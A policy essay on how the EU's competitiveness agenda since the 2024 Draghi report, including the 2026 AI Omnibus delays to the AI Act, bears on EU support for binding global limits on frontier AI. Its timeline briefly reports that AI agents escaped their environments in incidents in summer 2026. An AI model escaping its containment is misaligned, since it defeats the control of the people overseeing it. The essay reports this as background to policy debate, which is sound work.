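# The EU's competitiveness turn and its appetite for binding limits on AI

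## What the competitiveness turn is, and what counts as a binding limit

The competitiveness turn is the shift in the European Union's priorities, from September 2024 on, toward growth, investment and lighter regulation. Its usual starting point is a report on the EU's economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a note for the European Parliament's research service, describes how the European Commission, the EU's executive, then made competitiveness one of its priorities for 2024 to 2029.

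The turn has a spending side and a regulatory side. The Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for advanced models, and expects to mobilise around €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). It is also trying to simplify regulation through omnibuses, packages of amendments to existing laws that aim to cut companies' compliance costs. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2026) told Parliament that twelve omnibus proposals were cutting the burden by around €17 billion a year. Marcelin doubts that simplification alone will do much for innovation.

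The AI Omnibus amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the Act's main duties by a year or more. Seven weeks later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in her State of the Union speech for Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable AI models so that safety work and oversight can keep up. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found her call ironic from a Commission that had worked with the tech industry to deregulate.

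The delay suggests that the competitiveness turn made the EU less willing to champion international prohibitions on dangerous frontier AI, but the speech suggests it did not. The two may not conflict, because the delay concerned things like hiring software and medical devices, while the speech concerned self-improving models and autonomous agents. Settling whether they do requires knowing who speaks for the EU and exactly what the EU delayed.

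### Who decides

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, must both agree before a proposal becomes law. The European Council is separate from the Council of the EU and passes no laws. In it, the national leaders set the EU's general direction, under its president António Costa. The Council of the EU also authorises treaty negotiations and concludes the treaties, in most cases with Parliament's consent.

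A statement from one of these bodies therefore does not commit the others. For example, EPRS (2026), the Parliament's research service, describes the State of the Union speech as a tool of the Commission's accountability to Parliament, and the EU treaties do not require the speech. When von der Leyen calls for pacing, she is announcing the Commission's intention, but the governments that would have to approve a treaty have not yet taken a position.

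### The layers of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. EPRS's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. A system is the product that someone uses, while a model is the trained network underneath, which may be used in thousands of products.

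Three layers of the AI Act deal with systems. The first is Article 5, which bans certain practices. The best-known is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their social behaviour or personal traits over time, then treats them badly for it in an unrelated setting, for example by refusing them a flat. The second layer covers high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A company may sell one only if the system meets requirements that include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The third layer consists of transparency duties, which are lighter and apply more widely. For instance, the maker of an image generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

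The other two layers deal with models. Every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can handle a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. For example, they would have to attack their own model by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack, and document what happened. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can amend this threshold, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

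The Act does not use the term "frontier AI", and its nearest equivalent is the systemic-risk category. That category is wider than the frontier because a fixed computing threshold still covers models long after better ones have overtaken them.

The Omnibus treated these layers very differently:

| Layer | Original start date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
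| High-risk systems, listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older generators have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The layers can move separately because they are implemented and enforced differently. The high-risk rules need technical standards that tell companies what to do, and national authorities to supervise compliance. Both were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as the ground for postponement in its recitals, the numbered reasons that open an EU law. The rules for general-purpose models needed neither. The Commission alone enforces them, through its AI Office, and companies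 can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. That code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed it as adequate on 1 August, according to the law firm Arendt's chronology. The duties began to apply the next day.

So a delay to the hiring-software rules is weak evidence about the EU's attitude to frontier models. An unchanged date in the statute also does not show that the AI Office enforces the rule vigorously.

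### Three tests for an EU position

EU bodies produce bans, duties, codes, declarations and speeches about AI, which commentators tend to lump together as "regulation". They differ in whether they have legal force, whether they forbid something, and whether they concern frontier models. A binding limit is a rule with legal force that forbids an activity or sets conditions on it. A red line is stricter because it forbids an AI behaviour, capability or use outright, whatever the benefits.

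The ban on social scoring is legally binding, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. But it is not specific to frontier models, since a city could break it with a small model on its own servers as easily as with the most powerful model in the world. So the EU could enforce the ban fully without affecting frontier models.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using methods "reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A recital of the Act adds that evaluation should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market. This duty has legal force and concerns frontier models, but it does not forbid anything, because it specifies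 no test result that bars release.

Lawmakers draw a red line beforehand, whereas the Commission would decide case by case whether to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, using its own judgement of how much risk is too much. That power still makes the testing duty more than paperwork. The duty to reduce systemic risks is also backed by fines, so one could argue that it amounts to a ban on releasing a model whose risks the developer has not reduced.

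The duty also has a gap for frontier models. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. A limit on building a dangerous system, rather than selling it, would need a different rule.

In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at a summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks. The declaration deals directly with frontier models, but it has no legal force and forbids nothing. Even a declaration that included a ban would fail the legal-force test, because a signatory could ignore it without breaking any law.

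Each of these cases fails at least one test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, made roughly this complaint about the EU's position in September 2026. He told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and a credible answer to what it would do about a system that nobody can show to be under human control. A treaty clause forbidding the release of such a system would pass all three tests.

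Some instruments are hard to classify. The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary but tied to a binding duty, and EU lawmakers wrote that such codes have "limited legal effect". The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which can apply to a product built on a frontier model. But its recitals state that it should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities. Because the ban limits what products may do and not how capable models may be, it counts here as a prohibition without frontier scope.

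The tests describe the form of a position but are of little use in judging how strict it is or how hard anyone pushes for it. They also don't cover whether the EU promotes a limit abroad. A domestic rule could pass all three even if the EU did nothing to persuade the United States or China to adopt it, whereas championing an international prohibition requires trying to persuade them.

### From the Draghi report to Dublin

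The table below covers events from the Draghi report to the first in-depth discussion of AI among the EU's national leaders. The date of the Commission's proposal comes from the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the later steps come from the official text of the Regulation.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Draghi publishes the report on European competitiveness |
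| December 2024 | A new Commission takes office, again under von der Leyen |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on prohibited practices begin to apply |
| June 2025 | Poland, then chairing the Council of the EU, names simpler digital rules as a priority |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
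| 10 September 2025 | Von der Leyen tells Parliament that a European AI is crucial for independence |
| 16 September 2025 | The Commission calls for evidence on a digital omnibus |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its position on the AI Omnibus |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council of the EU approves it |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
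| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin to apply; the high-risk duties due that day do not |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents escape their environments in a series of incidents |
| 16 September 2026 | Von der Leyen calls for pacing the frontier |
| 13 November 2026 | National leaders discuss AI at an informal meeting in Dublin |

### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

The AI Act has been in force almost entirely during the competitiveness turn, so there is little earlier conduct under the Act to compare with the EU's conduct since September 2024. The Act entered into force only a month before the Draghi report, and its first bans began to apply five months after it. One can still compare today's positions with those EU bodies took while negotiating the Act, but negotiating a draft is different from implementing a law.

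The Draghi report's effect is also hard to isolate, because nobody can observe an EU that went through the same two years without it. Other governments are poor substitutes because none of them had a comparable AI law to delay.

Several causes acted at once. The late standards may well have forced some postponement regardless of what Draghi wrote. Elections in June 2024 strengthened far-right parties in the Parliament. In her 2026 speech, von der Leyen blamed wars in the Middle East for higher energy prices and borrowing costs, which would push any government to prioritise growth. Companies and the US administration campaigned for a pause over the same months. Any of these alone could have led to lighter regulation, and the dates don't show how much each contributed. The official reasons help only somewhat, because lawmakers choose which reasons to print and mix practical ones with economic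 ones. EU legislators cite both missing standards and "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" in the same recitals.

It is unclear how much the Draghi report contributed to the EU's competitiveness turn. In November 2024, two lawyers, Benizri and Fakirova, thought it might have little effect (*Is Europe About to Slow the Pace on Digital Regulations?*, 2024). It had come out after the elections, the French and German governments were weak, and a good deal of new digital law was already on the way. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus a year later. Perhaps the report was more influential than they expected, or perhaps later pressures led to the proposal and the report supplied the vocabulary.

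The hardest problem in judging whether the EU has retreated is the baseline, because it may never have campaigned for international prohibitions on frontier AI. Its own bans concern uses such as social scoring. If it was not promoting red lines for frontier AI in either 2023 or 2025, comparing the two years would show no change, even if the competitiveness turn had prevented a campaign that was about to begin.

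The assessment also depends on its end date. One ending in July 2026, when the Omnibus had just come into force, would show the EU loosening its AI rules. Two months later, von der Leyen, its most prominent official, asked for frontier development to slow down. She had not abandoned the earlier agenda, and in the same speech she called reviving the economy "our number one priority".

Comparisons inside the EU avoid some of these difficulties, since the same institutions faced the same pressures at the same time. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, kept the dates for general-purpose models and lengthened the list of bans. This uneven pattern suggests that the competitiveness turn did not weaken the appetite for limits in general, but there is more than one possible reason for it. Lawmakers may have worried more about frontier models than about hiring software. They may also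 have left the model rules alone because the code of practice was ready, or because few European companies make models large enough to incur the compliance costs.

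## Why a competitiveness agenda could weaken or strengthen support for global limits

Because few European companies train frontier models, the competitiveness turn could either weaken or strengthen support for global limits. A government that worries about falling behind may refuse anything that would slow its own developers further. But it may also support a worldwide limit because it would mostly restrain American and Chinese companies. Competitiveness concerns may also have no effect on support for frontier limits, because the rules that European companies complain about deal with other things.

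The effect of a competitiveness agenda on support for global limits depends largely on what leaders believe, for example about whether regulation caused Europe's lag and whether rivals would obey a common rule. Scholars disagree about both questions.

### The fear of falling behind

The simplest argument that a competitiveness agenda could weaken support for global limits is that limits on AI slow the companies that must obey them, and slower companies lose ground to foreign rivals. A government that puts growth first would not accept this, so it would oppose any limit, including an international one.

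In the United States, for example, members of Congress from both parties said that bills curbing the market power of the largest technology companies would hurt innovation. Representative Eric Swalwell feared the bills would make the country "less competitive, particularly to China" (Anu Bradford, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, 2024).

That fear was about losing ground to foreign competitors, since opponents said the bills would restrain American companies and leave foreign ones free. A limit that also applies to Chinese companies leaves relative positions much as they were. So a growth-minded government has a reason to refuse limits that only it would observe, but that reason doesn't apply to shared limits if it trusts its rivals to comply. If it suspects them of secretly training forbidden models, a shared limit looks no better than a unilateral one.

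The fear also makes more sense for the United States, which has a lead to protect by avoiding binding limits, than for the EU, which would be protecting a chance of catching up.

### Whether regulation caused the gap

The premise that limits make companies fall behind also has critics. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, denies that European regulation is the main cause of Europe's technology gap, though she accepts that the gap is large. By the figures she cites, European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 per cent.

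Bradford's best evidence is that Europe produced no equivalent of Google or Facebook in the years when they started, 1998 and 2004, even though the EU hardly regulated the digital economy before 2010. The EU's main law on online platforms at the time closely resembled the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Bradford also points out that the EU's later rules mostly affected the American giants, which kept innovating.

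Bradford offers four other explanations. A company that expands across the EU must deal with 24 official languages and many differing national laws. Investors provide too little money for the later stages of growth. Bankruptcy law punishes failure harshly, which discourages risky ventures. Immigration policy does little to attract foreign talent. In a shorter version of the argument, she adds inflexible labour markets.

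In *The Constitution of Innovation*, Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025) put much more of the blame on regulation. They cite an estimate that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, cut venture investment in European technology companies by 26 per cent relative to the United States. They argue that American giants can afford compliance and European start-ups cannot. This is a good answer to Bradford's point about the giants, because a rule can leave Google unharmed and still stop a European rival from growing. Bradford herself concedes part of it, citing research by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, who found that many apps left Google's store after the GDPR took effect.

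The Washington think tank ITIF extends the complaint to AI in *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024). It would ideally repeal the AI Act and replace it with narrow rules for each sector, though it considers this politically impossible. Its examples are Scale AI, an American start-up that put its European headquarters in London, and Meta, which held back a model from the EU and cited regulatory concerns. Both companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and these anecdotes don't show how much investment the Act deterred overall.

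Tal Zarsky, one of the scholars whose work Bradford disputes, reviewed her article in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Zarsky thought Bradford's points about timing and the American giants "can be countered", but called the research on the GDPR inconclusive. Some studies found less innovation in cutting-edge projects and more in work related to compliance. Researchers also lack a proper control group, because the GDPR applied to the whole EU at once.

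Meyers and de Streel (2026) take a middle position in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, arguing that the effect of regulation depends on its design. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in network equipment after the EU mandated GSM, a mobile-phone standard that the two companies had helped to develop. In digital technology, by contrast, the EU has often exported its rules without producing strong European companies. Meyers and de Streel wrote the paper for a research centre that received support for the project from Amazon, Microsoft and national regulators.

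The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Garicano and colleagues also blame the fragmented market, and cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that trade barriers inside the EU are equivalent to a tariff of 44 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. Bradford's timing argument shows that strict rules did not open the gap, but the rules may have widened it later.

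The dispute is of limited help in judging global limits. Its evidence comes from rules that burdened European companies more than others, which a worldwide limit need not do. Governments also cannot rely on Bradford's conclusion to show that a frontier limit would be harmless, because such a limit is meant to slow development.

Leaders' beliefs about regulation may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in early 2025 that far-reaching regulation had made the EU "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. A Commission that accepted this view would be suspicious of new limits in general, even if Bradford's account were correct.

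### The Brussels effect and lost credibility

Another argument that the agenda could weaken support for global limits concerns the EU's influence abroad. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) gave that name to the EU's ability to set rules for other markets without their governments' agreement. In the de facto form, a foreign company changes its product to keep access to European customers, then sells the same version everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta did this when they offered GDPR protections to users worldwide. In the de jure form, foreign governments copy the EU's law.

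Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions for the Brussels effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to write and enforce detailed rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical, too expensive or bad for their reputation to follow different rules outside Europe.

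The competitiveness turn affects political will, and frontier AI makes the last two conditions harder to meet. European customers stay where they are, so the EU can set terms for selling a model to them. But a developer can train the model in Texas or Shenzhen, where EU law does not apply until the company brings the model to Europe. The EU is therefore close to being an "AI middle power". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses that term for a jurisdiction without a frontier developer, which can't regulate the creation of models but can influence how companies deploy them and what developers must demonstrate. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did.

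The Brussels effect is also a better way to export testing duties than bans. Before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that parts of it would spread. They thought this was particularly likely for medical devices and for requirements such as risk management and record-keeping, because building two versions of the product would be costly. They saw only a small chance that the Act's bans would spread. A company can stop a forbidden practice in Europe and continue it elsewhere.

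According to the credibility argument, postponing parts of the AI Act suggests that the EU itself doubts the law, which gives other governments less reason to follow it. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard", words that *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* links to Bradford's theory. Analysts at the Spanish research foundation Funcas warned in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) that postponing key sections would weaken the EU. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* raises a similar worry about the omnibus.

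The argument needs two further premises to reach a conclusion about frontier limits. The first is that governments would have followed the EU on such limits because they admired the AI Act. Huq (2025), a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the EU has that much influence, arguing that similar laws in different countries reflect "no meaningful European hegemony" and that rivalry between the United States and China will confine agreement to less important questions. If so, the EU had little credibility to lose on frontier limits. Kamath and Teevan are more hopeful in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, where they argue that the effect is changing rather than dying and that the EU should write standards with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan.

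An EU with less influence could press for a treaty as hard as before and persuade fewer governments. The other premise, that it would also be less willing to campaign, therefore doesn't follow.

Bradford's theory gives a reason to expect more EU interest in treaties. She predicts that the EU will turn to international agreements where it has little regulatory capacity of its own, and where the Brussels effect does not reach its exporters' important markets, because those exporters would otherwise face competitors under looser rules. Limits on training fit this account fairly well, since controlling access to its market gives the EU little power over what happens in a foreign data centre. However, she warns that states rarely agree on a treaty when they doubt the benefits of common rules, and that treaties are difficult to enforce.

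### Who would pay for a global limit

A jurisdiction with few frontier AI developers gives up little under a worldwide limit, because the limit mainly restrains other countries' companies, and it still benefits from the added safety. On this reasoning, the EU's shortage of frontier developers, which worried Draghi, makes it a natural supporter of pacing AI development. In 2026, the European debate came to include the view that Europe does not need to build frontier AI.

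But Europe also uses AI that it does not build. If factories and hospitals become more productive by adopting better models, a limit that delays those models also delays the EU's productivity gains, even when it restrains no European developer. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals for such limits include an eventual end to the agreement, because broad restrictions prevent benefits as well as reducing risks.

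Support that requires little sacrifice may also have little influence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make the United States and China the initial members of its governing council, because their participation matters most. Other states with "specific leverage over AI development" could join the council later. The Netherlands might qualify, because the makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

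Another reason to support global limits is that a common rule removes the disadvantage of acting alone. Bradford describes how northern EU countries with demanding environmental standards had a strong incentive to turn them into European law, so that their own companies would not be at a disadvantage in the European market. By the same logic, a government whose AI companies must test and document their models should want foreign governments to demand the same.

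A government can also remove the disadvantage its rule creates for domestic companies by relaxing the rule, which doesn't require persuading Washington or Beijing. Each duty the EU relaxes gives European companies less reason to demand it abroad. The competitiveness argument for a global limit on training is weaker still, because the EU has no such limit at home and its companies therefore have no disadvantage to remove.

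The ambition to catch up weakens both reasons for support. If the planned gigafactories help companies such as France's Mistral reach the frontier, a global limit will restrain European companies too. A government that expects this has a reason to avoid binding limits now, while its developers are still small.

The best argument that a competitiveness agenda could strengthen support for global limits is that a ceiling restrains leaders before followers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives the example of a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Companies below the cap could keep increasing their computing power until they reached it, so a laggard might welcome a rule that holds the leaders in place. This argument loses its force when a government expects its own companies to reach the cap soon or wants them to overtake the leaders.

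### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate the effect of ambition with invented numbers, suppose that a limit on frontier AI, if every country applied it, would prevent harm worth 10 to the EU and cost the world's developers 20 in total. Let *s* be the EU's share of frontier development.

If the EU acts alone, the limit covers only its share *s* of AI development. Assuming that harm falls in proportion, the EU avoids harm worth 10*s* and its developers lose 20*s*, a net loss of 10*s* for any share above zero. If every country applies the limit, the EU avoids harm worth the full 10, while its developers still lose 20*s* because foreign developers bear the rest. The EU's net result is then 10 − 20*s*, less any retaliation from other governments and any loss from slower access to better models.

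The table compares a present share of 5 per cent with a hoped-for share of 30 per cent. The last row assumes that the EU loses 5 in total from retaliation and slower access.

| Case | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU acts alone | −0.5 | −3 |
| Global limit, no other costs | 9 | 4 |
| Global limit, other costs of 5 | 4 | −1 |

Ambition lowers the value of a global limit to the EU from 9 to 4, because the EU would expect its own developers to bear 6 of the 20 in costs instead of 1. The EU would still have reason to support the limit, but that support would be easier to break, since losses from retaliation and slower access would outweigh the benefit once they exceeded 4, rather than 9.

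US retaliation is a realistic risk for the EU to weigh. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. His demand concerned existing EU digital rules, and Washington might react differently to a treaty it had agreed to. The risk would be greatest while the EU was campaigning for a limit that the United States opposed.

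A government's ambition to reach the frontier also matters much more if it is a firm plan than if it is a distant hope. Suppose leaders see a one-in-five chance of reaching 30 per cent and otherwise expect to stay at 5 per cent. Their expected share is 10 per cent, and the global limit is still worth 8 before other costs.

The harm estimate matters even more. If the limit prevented harm worth 100 to the EU, it would be worth 99 with the small share and 94 with the large one, so the EU's ambition would hardly matter. If it prevented harm worth 5, it would be worth 4 with the small share and −1 with the large one. Leaders who regard frontier AI as a potential catastrophe can therefore pursue both European developers and global limits, while those who see a moderate risk have to choose between them.

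The calculation simplifies in ways that favour one side. It spreads the cost evenly across developers, although a ceiling would initially cost followers less than leaders. It also assumes no Brussels effect when the EU acts alone. If an EU rule on sales led developers to apply the limit to half of the world's frontier development, the EU would avoid harm worth 5 at a cost of 1, because its share of development is small. That gain of 4 is still less than the 9 from a global limit.

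Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* classifies countries by their vulnerability to an environmental problem and the cost of reducing it. Vulnerable countries with low costs become "pushers" for strict international rules, while less vulnerable countries with high costs become "draggers". By the same reasoning, the EU looks like a pusher for limits on AI, since it has a small share of frontier development. If it caught up, it would become an "intermediate", a country that is vulnerable but faces high costs.

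Such positions can change. The United States once led on environmental treaties but later fell behind the EU in ratifying them. *The United States, the European Union, and international environmental law* (Kelemen and Knievel, 2015) examines this reversal through domestic politics. National interests alone may therefore not fully explain the EU's conduct on AI either.

### Hiring software and frontier models

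The competitiveness turn may also have no effect on support for frontier limits. Rules on hiring software burden the many companies that make or use it, whereas a limit on frontier models would apply to a handful of developers. An official could therefore consistently want simpler rules for hiring software and tighter limits on frontier models.

Rules for frontier models may be hard to separate politically from rules that burden smaller companies. Both are in the AI Act, many of the same officials and lobbyists work on them, and Draghi's report criticised both the computing threshold for the most capable models and the burden on smaller companies. Meyers and de Streel warn that some firms may use the focus on competitiveness to seek the removal of rules that promote competition, which may have nothing to do with cutting red tape. Companies could use that focus against rules for frontier models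 in the same way.

### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about what the EU will write, enact, enforce and negotiate. The uneven delays in the Omnibus fit both the claim that the EU has little to lose from frontier limits and the claim that competitiveness and global limits are separate questions. The EU's diplomacy is a better way to distinguish these claims, because only an EU that sees an advantage in global limits would campaign harder for them than it did before the competitiveness turn.

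| Argument | Official texts | Legislation | Enforcement | Diplomacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of falling behind | Describe all AI limits as burdens | Loosens frontier rules along with the rest | Slow and cautious | Avoids or opposes global limits |
| Lost credibility | Make fewer claims to set global standards | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Proposes limits but persuades fewer governments |
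| Hope for European frontier developers | Stress European models and independence | Eases duties that European developers would face | Lenient toward European developers | Accepts shared testing, resists caps on training |
| Little to lose | Accept that others build the frontier | Keeps or tightens frontier rules | Firm, mostly toward foreign companies | Campaigns for worldwide limits |
| Common rule removes the disadvantage | Call for equal rules abroad | Keeps domestic duties while seeking equivalents | Steady, to preserve the case for equal treatment | Seeks US and Chinese participation |
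| Separate questions | Discuss growth and frontier risk separately | Changes rules on hiring software but not on frontier models | Unaffected by simplification | Continues as before the turn |

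## What the official reports and speeches say, 2024 to 2025

The predictions about official texts are the easiest to check, because the Commission publishes its plans and its president addresses the European Parliament every September. The table covers five texts from the first year of the competitiveness turn and, for comparison, one speech from the year before.

| Text | AI rules | Frontier risk | International limits |
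| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of the Union speech, September 2023 | AI Act as a model for the world | Quotes a warning about extinction | Global framework and minimum standards |
| Draghi report, September 2024 | AI Act as an example of a precautionary burden | None; the AI risk discussed is to jobs | None |
| Competitiveness Compass, January 2025 | Simplification is one of eight themes | Not among the themes | Not among the themes |
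| Paris summit speech, February 2025 | AI Act as one set of safety rules, with less red tape | Mentions ever more powerful models | None |
| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | AI Act as a source of trust and legal certainty | Not among the five pillars | "International engagement" listed under "Other" |
| State of the Union speech, September 2025 | Defends the EU's right to its own digital rules, without naming the AI Act | None | None |

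### Before the turn

In her 2023 State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen quoted a recent warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (*Ursula von der Leyens State of the Union tale*, a Danish archive's transcript). She told Parliament that the window for guiding the technology responsibly was narrowing, and that Europe and its partners "should lead the way on a new global framework for AI".

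Her framework had three parts. The first was guardrails, and she offered the AI Act, then still a draft, as "a blueprint for the whole world". The second was a scientific body modelled on the IPCC, which summarises climate research for governments. The third was responsible innovation, which included giving start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers and asking companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before it applied. She wanted the framework to lead to "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI".

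None of these proposals was a red line, since a scientific panel advises governments and von der Leyen named no capability or system that the global standards should forbid. The baseline for judging a retreat is therefore support for global AI governance, including on extinction risk, rather than a campaign for prohibitions.

In the 2023 speech, she raised concerns about both extinction and competitiveness. She announced that Draghi would write his report, promised proposals to cut companies' reporting duties by 25 per cent, and said Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its competitive edge.

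Two months later, at the Bletchley summit, von der Leyen said in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023) that she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason, though some people had told her it would take five years. She concluded that the safety of such complex machines would also be much more complex, and hoped that governments would "learn from the past, and act fast".

### The Draghi report

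Draghi's report came out on 9 September 2024 in two parts, a strategy and a longer volume of analysis and recommendations. He wrote it as an outside adviser, so it did not bind the European Commission. But according to the Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*, many of his recommendations went into von der Leyen's political guidelines and her instructions to the new commissioners.

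In the European Commission's strategy *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi estimates that the EU needs at least €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 per cent of its 2023 GDP. The Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, was worth 1 to 2 per cent of the recipients' GDP a year. Draghi's estimate covers defence and decarbonisation as well as digital technology, so it does not measure Europe's gap in AI.

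He reports that American developers had made about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017. American companies attracted 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups, and EU companies 6 per cent. He considers it too late to challenge the big American cloud providers but thinks EU companies could lead in "selected segments" of AI. He mainly hopes that existing industries will adopt AI, and he proposes a plan for ten sectors, including cars, energy and pharmaceuticals. He also argues that low trade barriers with the United States are "key to guarantee access to the latest AI models and processors". He does not discuss what a limit that delayed those models would cost European industry.

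Draghi counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the 27 member states, or about ten per country. He criticises many EU laws for taking a precautionary approach, prescribing how companies must behave to avert risks that may never materialise. His example is the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models above a computing threshold, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

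Draghi's example does not fit his argument well. He argues that complicated rules favour large companies, often foreign ones, because small companies can't afford to comply, but the threshold adds duties only for developers that use the most computing power. The rule is also meant for state-of-the-art models, so it is no flaw that they exceed the threshold. His own figures support a better objection. He reports that the cost of training frontier models had doubled or tripled every year for eight years and could reach $10 billion by the end of the decade. If European developers scale up their training at anything like that rate, they will cross a fixed threshold while still far behind the leaders.

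Draghi's recommendations are milder than his diagnosis. He wants the Commission to spend at least six months at the start of each term testing existing laws, to appoint a vice-president for simplification, and to exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can follow. In the chapters on innovation and governance, he does not ask for the AI Act to be repealed or delayed. The initiatives he would postpone are new proposals that do badly in a competitiveness test, not laws already in force.

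The second volume of Draghi's report has more on the AI Act. A passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels* recommends simpler rules and more uniform application of the GDPR "while removing regulatory overlaps" with the Act. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi also called the ambitions of both laws praiseworthy in principle but warned that their complexity could hold back European AI.

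Draghi was harsher in his spoken remarks than in his report. Three days after its publication, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the EU's privacy and AI legislation that "we are killing our companies". The strategy's chapters on innovation and governance contain nothing so blunt. People who cite the report as a verdict against the AI Act are often closer to what he said than to what he wrote. A year later he went further than the report and called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025).

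The threat to jobs is the only danger from AI that Draghi discusses in those chapters. He cites a survey in which almost 70 per cent of respondents favoured government restrictions on AI to protect employment, and he proposes better training in response. He says nothing there about catastrophic misuse, loss of control or an international agreement on AI. Since the Commission had asked for a report on competitiveness, this omission is weak evidence of what he or the Commission thought about frontier risk. It matters more that he used the Act's main frontier provision as an example of excess without mentioning its purpose, so officials who relied on his report to understand the rule would have learned only about its burdens.

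### The Competitiveness Compass

On 29 January 2025 the Commission turned Draghi's analysis into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass, which was the first major initiative of von der Leyen's second term. The eight themes shown in a graphic in the European Commission's *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass* (2025) include closing the innovation gap, reducing dependencies, financing and simplification, and none concerns the safety of new technology.

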